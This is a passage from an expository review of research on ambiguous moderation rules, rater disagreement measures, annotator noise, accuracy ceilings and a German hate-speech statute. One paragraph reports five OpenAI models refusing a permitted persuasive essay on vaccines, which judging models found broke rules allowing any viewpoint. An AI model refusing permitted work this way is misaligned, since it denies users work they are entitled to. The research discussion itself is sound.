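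They applied both methods to the five rules on which Qwen's twelve readings had disagreed most. The table paraphrases the best of the rewrites that most human annotators thought had kept the original meaning, and gives the average entropy on the 5,000 test conversations.

| Original requirement | Rewritten requirement | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Don't promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
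| Respect people's privacy, property and other rights | Don't infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, speech and religion | Contain nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimise threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce those risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

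These reductions are much larger than those from the prescribed methods, but the two experiments aren't comparable. The rewriting experiment used only Qwen with its twelve methods, so it doesn't show that different models would agree on the new wording. The two panels had disagreed strongly about which rules were ambiguous, so a rewrite that resolves a rule's ambiguity for Qwen may reduce it less for Llama.

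The first three rewrites also turned a duty into a prohibition. A strict reader might say that a soup recipe breaks the original rule because it doesn't oppose torture, but everyone can agree that it complies with the new rule because it doesn't promote torture. Much of the improvement may come from irrelevant cases like this. A platform whose rules are already prohibitions has less to gain from similar rewrites.

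Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, found a smaller benefit from rewriting. They used lists of principles that language models had inferred from people's choices between two chatbot answers. A model applied each list in two ways. It either read the whole list and chose the better answer, or applied each principle separately and took the majority result. The two methods agreed in 73% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. Removing weak principles and rewriting others using examples where they had failed raised agreement to 78%. The model's accuracy in predicting people's choices rose by only about one percentage point.

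Clifford et al. conclude that researchers should evaluate a list of rules together with whatever applies it, because the list doesn't include instructions for combining its rules. Bluesky's policy had the same gap. Clarifying each rule wouldn't have settled which one took priority for the post about punching Nazis. He et al. tested one rule at a time, so their method would not have detected this kind of ambiguity.

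### DELTA

Dong, Thorburn and colleagues call their measure DELTA, for Divergence Evaluation of Linguistic Text Ambiguity. Each rater answers two questions about a case, whether the policy permits it and whether the policy prohibits it. A rater who says it is permitted and not prohibited scores 1, and one who says the opposite scores 0. Anyone who gives the same answer to both questions scores 0.5. If x is the raters' average score, the disagreement on that case is 4x(1 − x). A policy's score is the average disagreement across cases.

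If seven of ten raters say the forum's rule permits the shortened bus-stop post and three say it prohibits it, x is 0.7 and the disagreement is 4 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.84. The formula doubles the chance that two random verdicts conflict, which here is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.42, so that an even split scores 1. The entropy of the same votes is 0.88, so the two measures are similar when every rater gives a firm answer.

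Unlike the entropy score, DELTA separates each rater's own uncertainty from the differences between raters. The first part is the average of 4x(1 − x) over the raters' individual scores, and the second is four times the variance of those scores. In the example above, every rater was certain, so the whole 0.84 comes from differences between them. If five raters instead say the post is permitted, one says it is prohibited and four score 0.5, the average is still 0.7 and the total is still 0.84, but 0.40 comes from uncertainty and 0.44 from differences.

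Individual uncertainty and disagreement between people may need different solutions. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues cite earlier work in which giving people more context reduced their uncertainty, while discussion reduced the differences between them. If the forum's moderators are individually unsure what "clear" means, a few examples might help. But if half of them are sure the post is acceptable and half are sure it isn't, the forum has to decide which group is right.

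DELTA also counts a policy's silence as ambiguity. If every rater agrees that a policy neither permits nor prohibits a case, they all rate it 0.5 and the case gets the maximum ambiguity score of 1. This makes sense for a university policy in the study that only "affirms its commitment to truth". But on a platform that allows whatever it doesn't prohibit, everyone would agree that a post the policy doesn't address stays up. Such a platform would get a more useful score by asking raters only whether the policy prohibits the post.

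### Simulated raters and real people

Dong, Thorburn and colleagues tested the measure on 20 university speech policies they had written themselves, ranging from a precise ban on true threats to a call for "mutual respect and civility". The cases were 20 real controversies from American campuses, such as a professor's Facebook post about the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. Thirty people, split equally among Democrats, Republicans and independents, rated each policy. The researchers told them to ignore their own opinions and apply the policy like a referee.

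The researchers then replaced the people with a language model. GPT-5 created 30 characters with opposing interests, such as a university administrator and a student activist. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a paragraph about each character's values and answered the two questions as that character.

The simulated and real raters ranked the policies in a somewhat similar order, with a Spearman correlation of 0.48 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones). With only 20 policies, a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.05 to 0.76. Simulated raters may therefore help a platform choose which rules to examine first, but they are a poor substitute for people when the decision matters. The study with real people also wasn't very expensive, at $6 each for about 300 participants.

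Dong, Thorburn and colleagues also tried the simpler method of showing a model the policy and asking how ambiguous it is. The ratings were only weakly related to people's disagreement. Telling the model to imagine different scenarios and people with different views didn't solve the problem. The researchers think the ratings depend too much on whether a policy sounds vague.

To test this, the researchers constructed ten vague-sounding policies whose cases had agreed answers, and ten concrete-sounding policies that each contained a disputed term. A ban on "truly sickening" images sounds vague, but everyone would agree on how to apply it to photos of either beheadings or birthday cakes. People would disagree, however, about whether a precise-sounding ban on praising violence against children covers a post that praises a parent for smacking a child. The direct ratings ranked the 20 policies in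 almost the reverse of the correct order, while DELTA identified all ten of the policies that produced agreement. This shows that direct ratings can fail badly, but it is weaker evidence for DELTA than it seems, because the researchers had also written the simulated raters to disagree about the disputed terms.

Direct ratings can work when the questions are more specific. *Can AI Fix Bad Rules?* (Hall and Paschal, 2026) studied prediction markets, where people bet on events and written rules determine who wins. GPT‑4.1 scored the rules on ten possible flaws, and the researchers trained a statistical model to predict disputes from those scores. When given a disputed contract and an undisputed one, the model identified the disputed one about three times in four. The most useful predictors were a vaguely defined question, an unclear person or organisation, and no stated source for settling the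 bet.

The evidence comes from real disputes, but it may overstate how well the method works. GPT‑4.1's training data might have included some of the disputes. Events that are hard to judge may also be hard to write rules for, in which case better wording wouldn't prevent every dispute. Hall and Paschal acknowledge both problems and haven't yet tested whether rewriting the rules reduces disputes. A platform could use its own appeals to build a similar checklist, with questions such as whether a rule defines each protected group.

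### Reasons to leave a rule vague

Ambiguity in a rule can be useful. A general rule can cover things its writers didn't foresee, such as new technology or a newly invented insult. It also gives the person applying it enough discretion to spare a post like the bus-stop story. Precise rules have gaps that users can exploit. A former Meta adviser who co-wrote *Can AI Fix Bad Rules?* recalls that teams put enormous effort into writing moderation rules, but posts still exposed loopholes in them.

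The main argument against vague rules is that people need fair warning. In the United States, courts can strike down a criminal law if it is too vague for ordinary people to know what it prohibits. For example, He and colleagues cite a 1971 case about a Cincinnati law against "annoying" assemblies. Officials can also enforce vague laws selectively. Similarly, a moderator could use a rule against "disrespect" to punish critics of the platform and leave its supporters alone.

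When a platform moderates with a language model, a vague word in the prompt leaves the decision to whatever the model learned in training, which the platform didn't choose and can't fully inspect. He et al. argue that the value of a broad standard depends on institutions that correct bad interpretations. Courts have appeals and precedents, but training a model on a constitution has nothing comparable. Platforms are in between, because many allow appeals. A broad rule is easier to defend if a person reviews the appeals and the platform adds the resulting decisions to its guidance.

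Some platforms may also want precision for a technical reason, since Chakrabarti and colleagues could train CoPE only on policies that gave a clear answer for nearly every post. A platform can publish a broad rule and give its model a longer, more precise one. This makes decisions more consistent, but users still don't know exactly what they may post.

A third argument for ambiguity is that it helps people compromise. Legislators who agree on a general aim can pass a vague law and leave the details for later. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues tested whether vague statements attract broader support, using four public consultations, one about Uber in Taiwan and three about climate policy in Austria. Participants fell into two groups with different voting patterns. The researchers scored each statement by its approval in whichever group liked it less, so only statements popular with both groups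 scored well. They found no reliable link between ambiguity and this score in three of the consultations. In the fourth, on energy, more ambiguous statements tended to score slightly lower.

The researchers also examined an experiment in which small groups of British people discussed political questions and rated statements that an AI system had written for them. When statements were more ambiguous, fewer people strongly agreed and more slightly agreed or were neutral, but the share who disagreed hardly changed. Ambiguity seems to have made supporters less enthusiastic without winning over many opponents.

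These results are good reason to doubt that vague wording makes a policy popular with the public, but they are weak evidence about negotiations. A few legislators or company executives may accept a vague text because each expects to influence how others apply it later, which people rating statements online can't do. The ambiguity scores also came from simulated raters, which the researchers hadn't compared with people on these topics.

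### When agreement is misleading

The easiest way to remove ambiguity is to make a rule cruder. If the forum dropped its exception and banned all slurs, moderators would almost always agree, but they would also delete the bus-stop post. The rule's entropy and DELTA scores would still improve, because neither measures whether the decisions are the ones the forum wanted.

He and colleagues asked seven annotators whether each rewrite had substantially changed the rule's meaning. Most rewrites from the trained model passed this test, but most from the simpler method failed. For example, the simpler method's rewrite of the rule on long-term risks to humanity required every response to include an original song or rhyme that promoted good behaviour. Six annotators said the meaning had changed, and the seventh was unsure.

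The reward for changing few characters gives only limited protection against this, since adding "not" changes four characters and reverses a rule. The annotators are a better safeguard, but they compared only the wording. Nobody checked whether the models' decisions under the new rules matched the ones people would make. Low entropy could mean that the models now apply the rule correctly or that they all misread it the same way.

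Models are especially likely to share a misreading if they learned from similar data. If they all learned to treat a word as a slur, for example, they might agree on flagging it even in a community that uses it affectionately. Four of the five models on He and colleagues' first panel came from two families, and the panel for the rewriting experiment was a single model.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues describe a case in which five OpenAI models all refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The models that judged the responses found that the refusals broke OpenAI's rules, which allow any topic and any point of view. The refusals are defensible because the rules also require accuracy, but agreement among the five models doesn't show that they followed the rules.

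Moderators can check a rewritten rule by applying the old and new wording to the same posts. Suppose the forum replaces "if the post makes that purpose clear" with "if the post explicitly condemns the slur". Moderators who had disagreed about the shortened bus-stop post would now agree to delete it, which might be what the forum wanted. But they might also delete the full version, which everyone had agreed to leave up under the old rule, because the user rebukes the people who laughed but never condemns the word.

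## What human disagreement does to an accuracy score

Annotators will disagree about how to label some posts, however carefully a platform rewrites a rule. Most benchmarks keep only the majority label, so they count a model's answer as wrong when it matches the minority label. Whether this is fair depends on why the annotators disagreed.

### Why annotators disagree

Suppose moderators on the forum review a version of the bus-stop post without its last sentence, and most leave it up but four flag it. One was tired and pressed the wrong button. Another didn't see the rest of the thread, in which the user had already condemned the insult. A third thinks a purpose is "clear" only if the user states it. Strangers have often shouted that word at the fourth, who thinks nobody should have to read it, even in a complaint.

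Better labelling can correct the slip and supply the missing thread, but careful moderators will keep disagreeing about what "clear" means until someone rewrites the rule or issues guidance. The fourth moderator may understand the rule and disagree with it. The forum can tell its staff to apply the rule anyway, but the rule still reflects somebody's values.

Paid annotators often make careless mistakes. In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2021) gave 1,228 American adults a definition of hate speech, asked them to confirm that they understood it, and mixed three test items with obvious answers into the posts. These checks ruled out 371 people, or 30%.

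The other causes are harder to identify. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) tried to infer each annotator's working policy from the labels alone, since people often can't explain accurately how they reached a decision. A language model first lists features that might matter, such as a mention of a weapon. Software then marks which features each text contains, without judging whether they are harmful. Finally, a simple statistical model finds the features or combinations that lead an annotator to answer "unsafe". Researchers can compare the resulting list of rules with another annotator's.

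Oesterling and colleagues tested the inferred rules by telling GPT‑4o to treat weapons as safe in one run and drugs as safe in another, and the rules reflected the difference. For five language models acting as annotators, the rules correctly predicted 71% to 83% of labels on new texts.

The researchers then applied the method to 350 chatbot conversations. For each one, 123 people had rated whether the chatbot's replies were safe. Some apparently misunderstood the task and answered "unsafe" whenever the user had said something harmful, even if the chatbot had responded well. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The instructions didn't clearly cover either case.

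Labels alone can't fully distinguish between these explanations. A person who marks every conversation with a racist user as unsafe may have misread the question, or may believe that any friendly reply to a racist does harm. Each person also gave only 350 labels, so some of the inferred rules may be due to chance. The method is probably most useful for deciding what to ask annotators about.

### How identity and beliefs affect labels

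People's beliefs affect their labels even when they share a definition. In a study by Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues, the 857 participants who passed the checks all labelled the same 56 posts from the social network Gab, using the same definition of hate speech. Each post mentioned one of eight groups, such as Muslims, women or communists. The participants also rated a typical member of each group on traits such as intelligence and friendliness.

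People who rated a group as more competent labelled more posts about it as hate speech. Each extra point on the eight-point scale was associated with about 3% more hate labels, which adds up to 23% between the lowest and highest ratings. Each point was also associated with about 25% lower odds of disagreeing with other participants about that group. Warmth ratings made no clear difference.

The researchers deliberately chose posts that had divided trained annotators, so beliefs probably matter less for ordinary posts. The link may also partly reflect something else, such as political views.

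Oesterling and colleagues also found differences between demographic groups. In one conversation, a chatbot responded kindly to a user who insisted that the Earth was flat, then changed the subject to Mount Everest. Millennials were more likely than older people to call this unsafe. Annotators with less education accepted a chatbot's suggestion of tea for a cough, while college-educated annotators objected to it, perhaps because it resembled medical advice. Training annotators better wouldn't necessarily remove such differences, because they may have understood the question and still disagreed about what is harmful.

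### The ceiling on accuracy

Suppose all annotators would agree on 80 of every 100 posts and would split 60 to 40 on the other 20. The best a model can do is give the majority view every time. If researchers score it against one randomly chosen annotator per post, it will match all the labels on the unanimous posts and 60% of those on the others:

0.80 × 1 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.92

On average, no model can score above 92%, because the other 8% depends on which annotator the researchers happened to pick. In general, the highest average accuracy a model can reach is the share of annotators who chose the majority label, averaged across all posts.

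Suppose annotators split 60/40 on a fifth of posts and agree on the rest. A model that always chose the majority label would match a randomly chosen annotator 92% of the time. A second annotator would match 90.4% of the time, because two random people give a split post the same label only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). The model scores higher only because it never chooses the minority label.

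Many benchmarks use the majority label of three annotators instead. On a split post, that label will match the more popular view if two or three of the annotators hold it, which has a probability of 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³, or 64.8%. The ceiling rises to 93%. Larger panels raise it further:

| Reference label | Score of a model that always gives the majority view |
|---|---|
| One annotator | 92.0% |
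| Majority of three | 93.0% |
| Majority of five | 93.7% |
| Majority of 101 | 99.6% |
| Three annotators, with disputed posts dropped | 98.5% |

With 101 annotators, the model looks almost perfect, even though 40% of people would still reject the decision on each of the 20 split posts. A large panel reliably shows what most people think, but the score no longer reflects how many disagree.

Dropping disputed posts has a similar effect. With three annotators, a split post stays in the benchmark only if all three agree, which has a probability of 0.6³ + 0.4³, or 28%. That leaves 85.6 of the original 100 posts on average. The model matches the label on 84.3 of them and scores 98.5%. But the platform still has to decide posts like the ones the researchers dropped.

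The score is also a poor measure of how well a model handles disputed posts. A model that got all the unanimous posts right and labelled the rest at random would score 90% against one annotator, two points below the maximum.

### Separating noise from stable disagreement

These calculations assume that every label is a considered opinion, but annotators also make mistakes and contradict themselves. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) introduced a way to remove that noise. It defines an annotator's primary label as the one they would give most often if they labelled the same post many times without remembering their earlier answers.

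To estimate how often people depart from their primary label, the researchers used cases in which someone had labelled the same comment twice. If f is the chance that a label differs from the primary one, two labels from the same person conflict with probability r = 2f(1 − f), because exactly one of them must have departed from it. Solving for f gives

f = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) ÷ 2

The main dataset, from Jigsaw, a Google company, contained 1.8 million online comments that people had labelled as toxic or not. On comments where 55% to 60% of annotators agreed on a label, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time. This means f, the chance that a person departs from their usual, or primary, label, is about 0.176. Suppose 60% of the labels on a comment are "toxic". If s is the share of people whose primary label is "toxic", then 0.60 = s(1 − f) + (1 − s)f, so s = (0.60 − 0.176) ÷ (1 − 0.352),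 or about 0.65. Removing the noise therefore changes a 60–40 split to about 65–35, and most of the disagreement remains.

Gordon and colleagues then scored a hypothetical model that always gives the majority label and a real model from a public competition. The table compares the usual scores with scores against individual annotators' estimated primary labels. ROC AUC is the probability that a model rates a random toxic comment as more toxic than a random acceptable one, so 0.5 is chance level.

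| Model | Scored against | Precision | Recall | ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the majority label | Majority label | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Always gives the majority label | Individual annotators | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Competition model | Majority label | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Competition model | Individual annotators | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.73 |

The hypothetical model's recall of 0.49 means that about half of all "toxic" judgments concerned comments that most annotators considered acceptable. Better language models cannot change that, because it depends only on how the annotators judged the comments. The competition model, however, is long obsolete, so its scores are not evidence about current systems.

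Only the hypothetical model's accuracy is strictly the highest possible, though Gordon and colleagues describe its other scores that way too. Another model could get higher recall by flagging more comments, or a higher ROC AUC by giving graded scores instead of yes-or-no answers.

The correction for noise is also incomplete. For 577 comments, at least one person had labeled the same comment three or more times, so the researchers could observe that person's primary label more directly. The correction closed only 27% of the gap between accuracy on the raw labels and accuracy on these primary labels, so the true ceiling may be somewhat higher than they estimated.

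Disagreement was much less of a problem in some other tasks. A model that always gave the majority answer would reach 99.7% accuracy at choosing the meaning of a word in a sentence and 91.1% at naming the object in a small photo, but only 62.6% at rating the credibility of news articles.

Applying a detailed policy depends less on personal taste than judging whether a comment is toxic, so the maximum possible accuracy should be higher for moderation under written rules. But rules don't eliminate disagreement. Gordon and colleagues cite research in which moderators of a popular Reddit community disagreed on 29% of removed posts.

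The posts that a model flags are often the most disputed. In one study of about 24,000 tweets, 5% were labelled hate speech by a majority of the annotators who saw them, but only 1.3% were labelled so unanimously. If each disputed hate label had come from a two-to-one vote, a model that always gave the majority view would have a precision of about 75% when checked against a single annotator's labels. Its overall accuracy could still be well above 90%, since most tweets are plainly harmless.

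### Choosing whose judgment counts

A model trained on majority labels learns the views of whoever happened to label the data. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) proposed choosing those people deliberately. A platform specifies the make-up of a jury of twelve, such as an equal number of men and women. The system then predicts how each juror would rate a post and averages the ratings. It repeats this with 100 juries of the same make-up and uses the median result.

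The jury system was trained on 107,620 comments, each rated for toxicity by five people on a scale from 0 to 4. An ordinary classifier's predictions of individual ratings were wrong by an average of 0.90 points. Adding the annotators' demographic groups reduced the error to 0.81, and adding their identities reduced it to 0.61. Group information provided only about a third of the improvement, which is a good reason not to assume that all women or all conservatives think alike. The ordinary classifier was also less accurate for some groups than for others. Its average error was 1.12 for Black annotators and 0.83 for Asian annotators, compared with 0.65 and 0.62 for the jury system.

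Sixteen volunteer moderators, mostly from Discord, designed juries that had, on average, 2.9 times as many non-white members as the original pool of annotators. The juries' decisions differed from the ordinary classifier's on 13.6% of comments. Pairs of annotators disagreed about those comments 46.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the other comments.

The choice of jurors may not explain all of those changes. The jury system also predicted average ratings more accurately than the ordinary classifier when both used the same annotators (an error of 0.27 instead of 0.41), so some decisions would probably have changed even with a jury that matched the original pool. Comparing the moderators' juries with a matched jury would have shown how much the choice of jurors mattered.

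The underlying language model is now out of date, but platforms still have to decide whose judgment should count. A platform that puts its policy in a prompt could still use a jury to set the reference labels for disputed posts. Gordon and colleagues warn that someone could pick jurors to get a particular result, and that a company could blame the jury for decisions it should answer for itself. A jury could also override a rule instead of interpreting it. Forum members who are often the targets of slurs are well placed to say whether a post's purpose is clear, but if they delete every post that contains a slur, they are overriding the forum's exception.

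### The same instructions for people and models

Jury learning used people's general sense of what is toxic. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) tested whether models apply written instructions as consistently as people do. They took one yes-or-no question from each of 14 political science studies, such as whether a text contains negative campaigning. For each question, they wrote a codebook of labelling instructions and drew 100 texts from the original study. The three authors, all doctoral students, labelled the texts without discussing them, and 13 language models labelled the same texts using the same codebooks.

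The results use Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but works for more than two raters. In the seven studies where the authors agreed most, their average alpha was 0.61, while their agreement with the models ranged from 0.47 to 0.64. In the other seven, the authors' alpha was 0.28, and their agreement with the models ranged from 0.29 to 0.44. These ranges leave out Mistral 7B, the oldest model, which did worse. The 165 crowd workers who labelled some of the texts agreed with the authors less than the models did.

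Nakamura and colleagues also took two of the authors at a time and checked how often the models agreed with the third. In the more reliable studies, the models matched the third author on 89% of texts when the other two agreed and 66% when they disagreed. If two people disagree on a yes-or-no question, the third must be in the majority, so the models sided with the majority on about two-thirds of the split texts. If people in general would divide two to one on these texts, a model that always gave the more popular answer would score 67%, so 66% may be close to the highest possible score.

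In one study, the researchers rewrote the codebook with clearer definitions and guidance on mixed cases, and their agreement with each other rose from an alpha of about 0.27 to 0.64. They had an advantage because they had written the new rules and already labelled the same texts. But most of the recent models also agreed with them more, which suggests that the wording itself helped. Two small older models did worse with the longer instructions.

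Nakamura and colleagues conclude that quality alone gives little reason to prefer careful human labels over those of capable models. That is reasonable for people who have only read the instructions, but less certain for a platform's own reviewers, because the authors had no training or practice round and none of the tasks was content moderation. High agreement also doesn't rule out shared mistakes.

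### Disagreement between models as a warning

Nakamura and colleagues' results also support sending posts to human reviewers when models disagree about them. They measured disagreement between models as 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that answer yes. This is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. In the more reliable studies, it averaged 0.075 on texts where the authors were unanimous and 0.250 on texts where they had disagreed.

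The difference is large, but thirteen models that split eleven to two would score roughly 0.250. Even on texts that divide people, most models tend to give the same answer, so a platform that waited for an even split between models would miss many disputed posts. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) compared majority votes by models with majority votes by crowd workers on posts about US elections. The two matched well for clearly defined categories but less well for subjective ones such as satire.

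The models' reasons may be a better guide than their votes to which posts need human review. Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, ran GPT‑5.4 Nano five times on each of 1,000 posts, with prompts that emphasised harm, context, community norms, free expression or the law, and measured how similar the five explanations were. Their main candidates for human review were posts with similar explanations but different conclusions, because the runs seemed to differ on what to do about the post rather than on how to interpret it.

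The task was to identify the quarter of posts that had divided human annotators most. Combining the model's votes with the similarity of its reasons gave a ROC AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.66 for the votes alone. The F1 was 0.59, while sending every post for review would have given 0.40. The improvement is modest and requires five model responses per post. The prompts also asked for different points of view, so disagreement among the responses can't show why people disagree. A post could divide annotators because they value free speech differently or because several of them missed a joke.

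### Predicting how people will split

A model could also predict how annotators split. A soft label records that split, such as 70% yes, instead of a single verdict. Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer used soft labels in *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2025) to test models on 300 posts that TikTok had removed around a German state election. They scored the models against the majority label on questions where people mostly agreed, and used the Brier score on the rest. The Brier score here is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual shares, so lower is better. If three of five annotators say yes and the model predicts 100%, the score for that post is (1 − 0.6)², or 0.16.

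On one disputed question, whether a post expressed intolerance, the medium-sized Gemma 3 model had a Brier score of 0.17, while the largest had 0.31. A program that always answered 50% could never score worse than 0.25. Ruiz and colleagues suggest that training models to follow instructions may also make them too confident. They tested only two older families of models, and they grouped questions rather than individual posts by how much people agreed. The result is still a clear example of a large model giving firm answers where people were divided.

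In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested models with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters on five datasets, including one on hate speech. Some were ordinary chat models, which either answered immediately or reasoned first. Others, from the DeepSeek-R1 series, were specially trained to reason on problems whose answers software can check, such as maths problems.

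On the most divided texts, the specially trained models predicted the split better than their ordinary counterparts in only 18% of comparisons. Reasoning did improve the ordinary models' predictions in 70% of comparisons. Ni and colleagues read a small sample of the explanations and found that 85% of those from the specially trained models were based on the assumption that everyone would apply the guidelines in the same way. The ordinary models' explanations focused more on differences in people's backgrounds.

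The results for hate speech were less clear. On the most divided posts, the average error in the predicted share was 0.233 for ordinary models without reasoning, 0.207 for ordinary models with reasoning, and 0.222 for the specially trained models. On a random sample of posts, the specially trained models did best, with an error of 0.177. The models are from early 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

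None of the models predicted the size of the split well on the most divided hate-speech posts. The minority on these posts made up between a third and half of the annotators, so always answering 50% would have been wrong by at most 0.167, while the best model's average error was 0.170. A platform could use that fixed answer only if it already knew which posts were divided. In the hate-speech data, a small model trained on human labels identified those posts better than any of the large models.

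Ni and colleagues got better predictions in more than 90% of comparisons by asking the model what percentage of people would say yes than by asking for one answer ten times and counting the results. Repeated runs mostly measure the model's certainty, which can be high even for a post that divides people.

*The Ghost Annotator* (2026) examines a more extreme case, in which a model chooses a label that no human annotator chose. Lai, Urbinati and colleagues call this a ghost prediction. They tested four small models on four datasets in which people had rated texts for hate speech, violence, offensiveness or acceptability. They measured a model's uncertainty by comparing how unusual each label was with the model's results on a separate set of examples. The larger of these models were more confident than the smaller ones when they made ghost predictions, so a platform can't rely on a model's confidence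 to catch them.

The share of ghost predictions, meaning ratings that no annotator gave, is hard to compare between datasets because it depends on the number of annotators. In one dataset, about 32 annotators rated each text and together used 92% of the available ratings, so a rating picked at random would be a ghost prediction only 8% of the time. In another, about six annotators per text used 35% of the ratings, so a random rating would be a ghost prediction 65% of the time.

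Lai and colleagues also used the method to find which people the models resembled least. With ghost predictions from three of the datasets, it was always young men from Sub-Saharan Africa. The researchers attribute this to bias in the models' original training data. The evidence is weak, however. About 22% of these men were among the quarter of annotators most similar to the model. In a group of 169, that is about 37 people instead of the expected 42, which could easily be chance. When the ghost predictions came from the dataset these men had labelled, one of the four models resembled them more than average.

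### One right answer or a soft label

Many policy teams hold that a written rule has one right answer for each post. On this view, disagreement is an error, and experts who know the rule should settle it. Chakrabarti and colleagues took this approach to the training data for CoPE. Nakamura and colleagues' rewritten codebook supports the view, because it roughly halved the disagreement. A rule also applies to people who dislike it. If 40% of annotators would delete the full bus-stop post because they never want to see the slur, the forum may have a reason to change its rule, but those annotators have still misapplied the current one.

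The principle works less well when experts disagree. Gordon and colleagues' *Jury Learning* cites a study in which three professional fact-checkers were unanimous on only half of the links they reviewed. If experienced moderators know the rule and all the facts but still disagree about what "clear" means, the head of policy can choose one reading, and from then on there is a right answer. But a model that chose the other reading the day before didn't misread the rule, so counting its decision as an error would be misleading.

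The alternative is to keep the split among annotators as a soft label. The forum can then see which decisions many people would reject and which posts need a second look. But a raw split combines all the causes of disagreement. A label of 70% might mean that the rule is unclear, or that 30% of annotators never saw the thread. As Gordon and colleagues argued in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, a model could predict every split perfectly and still make decisions that many users reject, because the platform must either remove a post or leave it up.

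The forum should first correct slips, supply missing context and set aside labels from people who rejected the rule instead of applying it. If the text of the rule then settles a case, experts can give it a single label. A soft label makes sense for the disagreements that remain.

The forum still needs a threshold to turn that soft label into a decision, and the threshold depends on how bad it considers each kind of error. Suppose 60% of its moderators think a post breaks the rule. Under a simple majority, the forum would delete it. But if the forum considers a wrongful deletion twice as bad as a missed violation, and treats the 60% as the probability that the post breaks the rule, deleting the post has an expected harm of 2 × 0.4, or 0.8, while leaving it up has an expected harm of 0.6, so the post should stay. With that weighting, the forum should delete a post only if more than two-thirds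 of moderators would flag it.

Accuracy scores can also reflect the remaining disagreement. Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range instead of assigning every ambiguous text to one category. They developed the method for estimates such as the share of texts in a category, but the same idea works for accuracy. If a model is right on 76 of 80 settled posts and the other 20 have two defensible answers, its accuracy is between 76% and 96%, depending on how the forum decides those 20. The model's 95% accuracy on the settled posts is a better guide to whether it can apply the rule. The range will narrow as the forum settles more disputed posts, provided it adds those decisions to the guidance given to moderators and the model.

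## Tests of models against criminal law

A platform can decide what its own rules mean, but only the courts can do so for a criminal statute. A model that applies a statute therefore needs legal knowledge that isn't in the text. Its mistakes can also be more serious, because a post that would get its author banned under a platform's policy might lead to prison under the law.

### The elements of section 130(1)

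Much of the research concerns one German law, section 130(1) of the Criminal Code, on incitement to hatred. The penalty is between three months and five years in prison. Lawyers call the separate conditions for an offence its elements, and a court can convict only if it finds every one of them. In plain words, section 130(1) has three:

- The post targets a national, racial, religious or ethnic group, another section of the population, or a person because they belong to one of these.
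- The user incites hatred against the target, calls for violent or arbitrary measures against it, or violates people's human dignity by insulting, maliciously maligning or defaming it.
- The post is suited to disturbing the public peace.

A post can be vile without meeting every element of an offence. Von Cossel (2026), in *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping*, discusses one that calls Germans "potatoes" and a subhuman race that deserves to be wiped out. The post calls for violence against a national group, but Germans are the majority in Germany and don't face a realistic threat of exclusion. On von Cossel's reading, the post therefore can't disturb the public peace and isn't punishable under section 130(1). A reader who knew only the words of the statute would probably conclude that it is punishable.

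Courts have also given the statute's words narrower meanings than they have in everyday speech. *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech* (Zufall, Hamacher and colleagues, 2022) summarises the German case law. To incite hatred, a user must intend to create or intensify an emotionally heightened hostile attitude towards the group, and the post must be capable of doing so. Rejection or contempt isn't enough. A user who writes that they can't stand a certain religion's followers may therefore break a platform's policy without inciting hatred in the legal sense.

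Finally, a court has to weigh freedom of expression, which Article 5 of the German constitution protects, against public peace and the dignity of the people under attack. According to an article in the legal journal *JUSTICE*, a conspiracy theory that mixes factual claims with opinions counts as protected expression when there is doubt.

If the man at the bus stop had posted his insult online, the forum could have deleted it immediately because its rule bans slurs. Under section 130(1), a prosecutor would have to show that he attacked the woman because of her ethnicity, that the insult violated human dignity, and that it could disturb the public peace. The prosecutor might instead consider section 185, which covers personal insults.

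### A thousand German posts

Zufall and colleagues wanted to know whether people without legal training could decide whether a post is punishable by working through smaller steps. They first collected decisions from public prosecutors to use as reference labels. German prosecutors must open an investigation when they see a punishable post, so the researchers gave them 156 invented, unpublished posts.

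In *Conditioning Large Language Models on Legal Systems?*, Ludwig, Zesch and Zufall (2025) gave one group of laypeople the text of section 130 and asked them to decide directly whether each post was punishable. Another group followed a step-by-step scheme, answering separate questions about the target and about what the user was doing to it, and the researchers derived the verdict from the answers. Kappa was 0.31 with the statute alone and 0.48 with the scheme, still well below the 0.79 for legally trained experts.

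For the full dataset, Zufall and colleagues adapted the scheme to an EU decision that obliges every member state to punish incitement to hatred or violence. A post counts as punishable if it targets a group defined by race, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin, and incites hatred or violence against that group. The dataset has 1,000 German posts from five sources:

| Source | Posts | Punishable |
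|---|---|---|
| Invented posts | 157 | 13.5% |
| Web search for posts mentioned in court decisions | 80 | 6.2% |
| An initiative against hate speech | 88 | 10.2% |
| Tweets that an earlier project had labelled abusive or insulting | 425 | 0.9% |
| Other tweets from that project | 250 | 0% |

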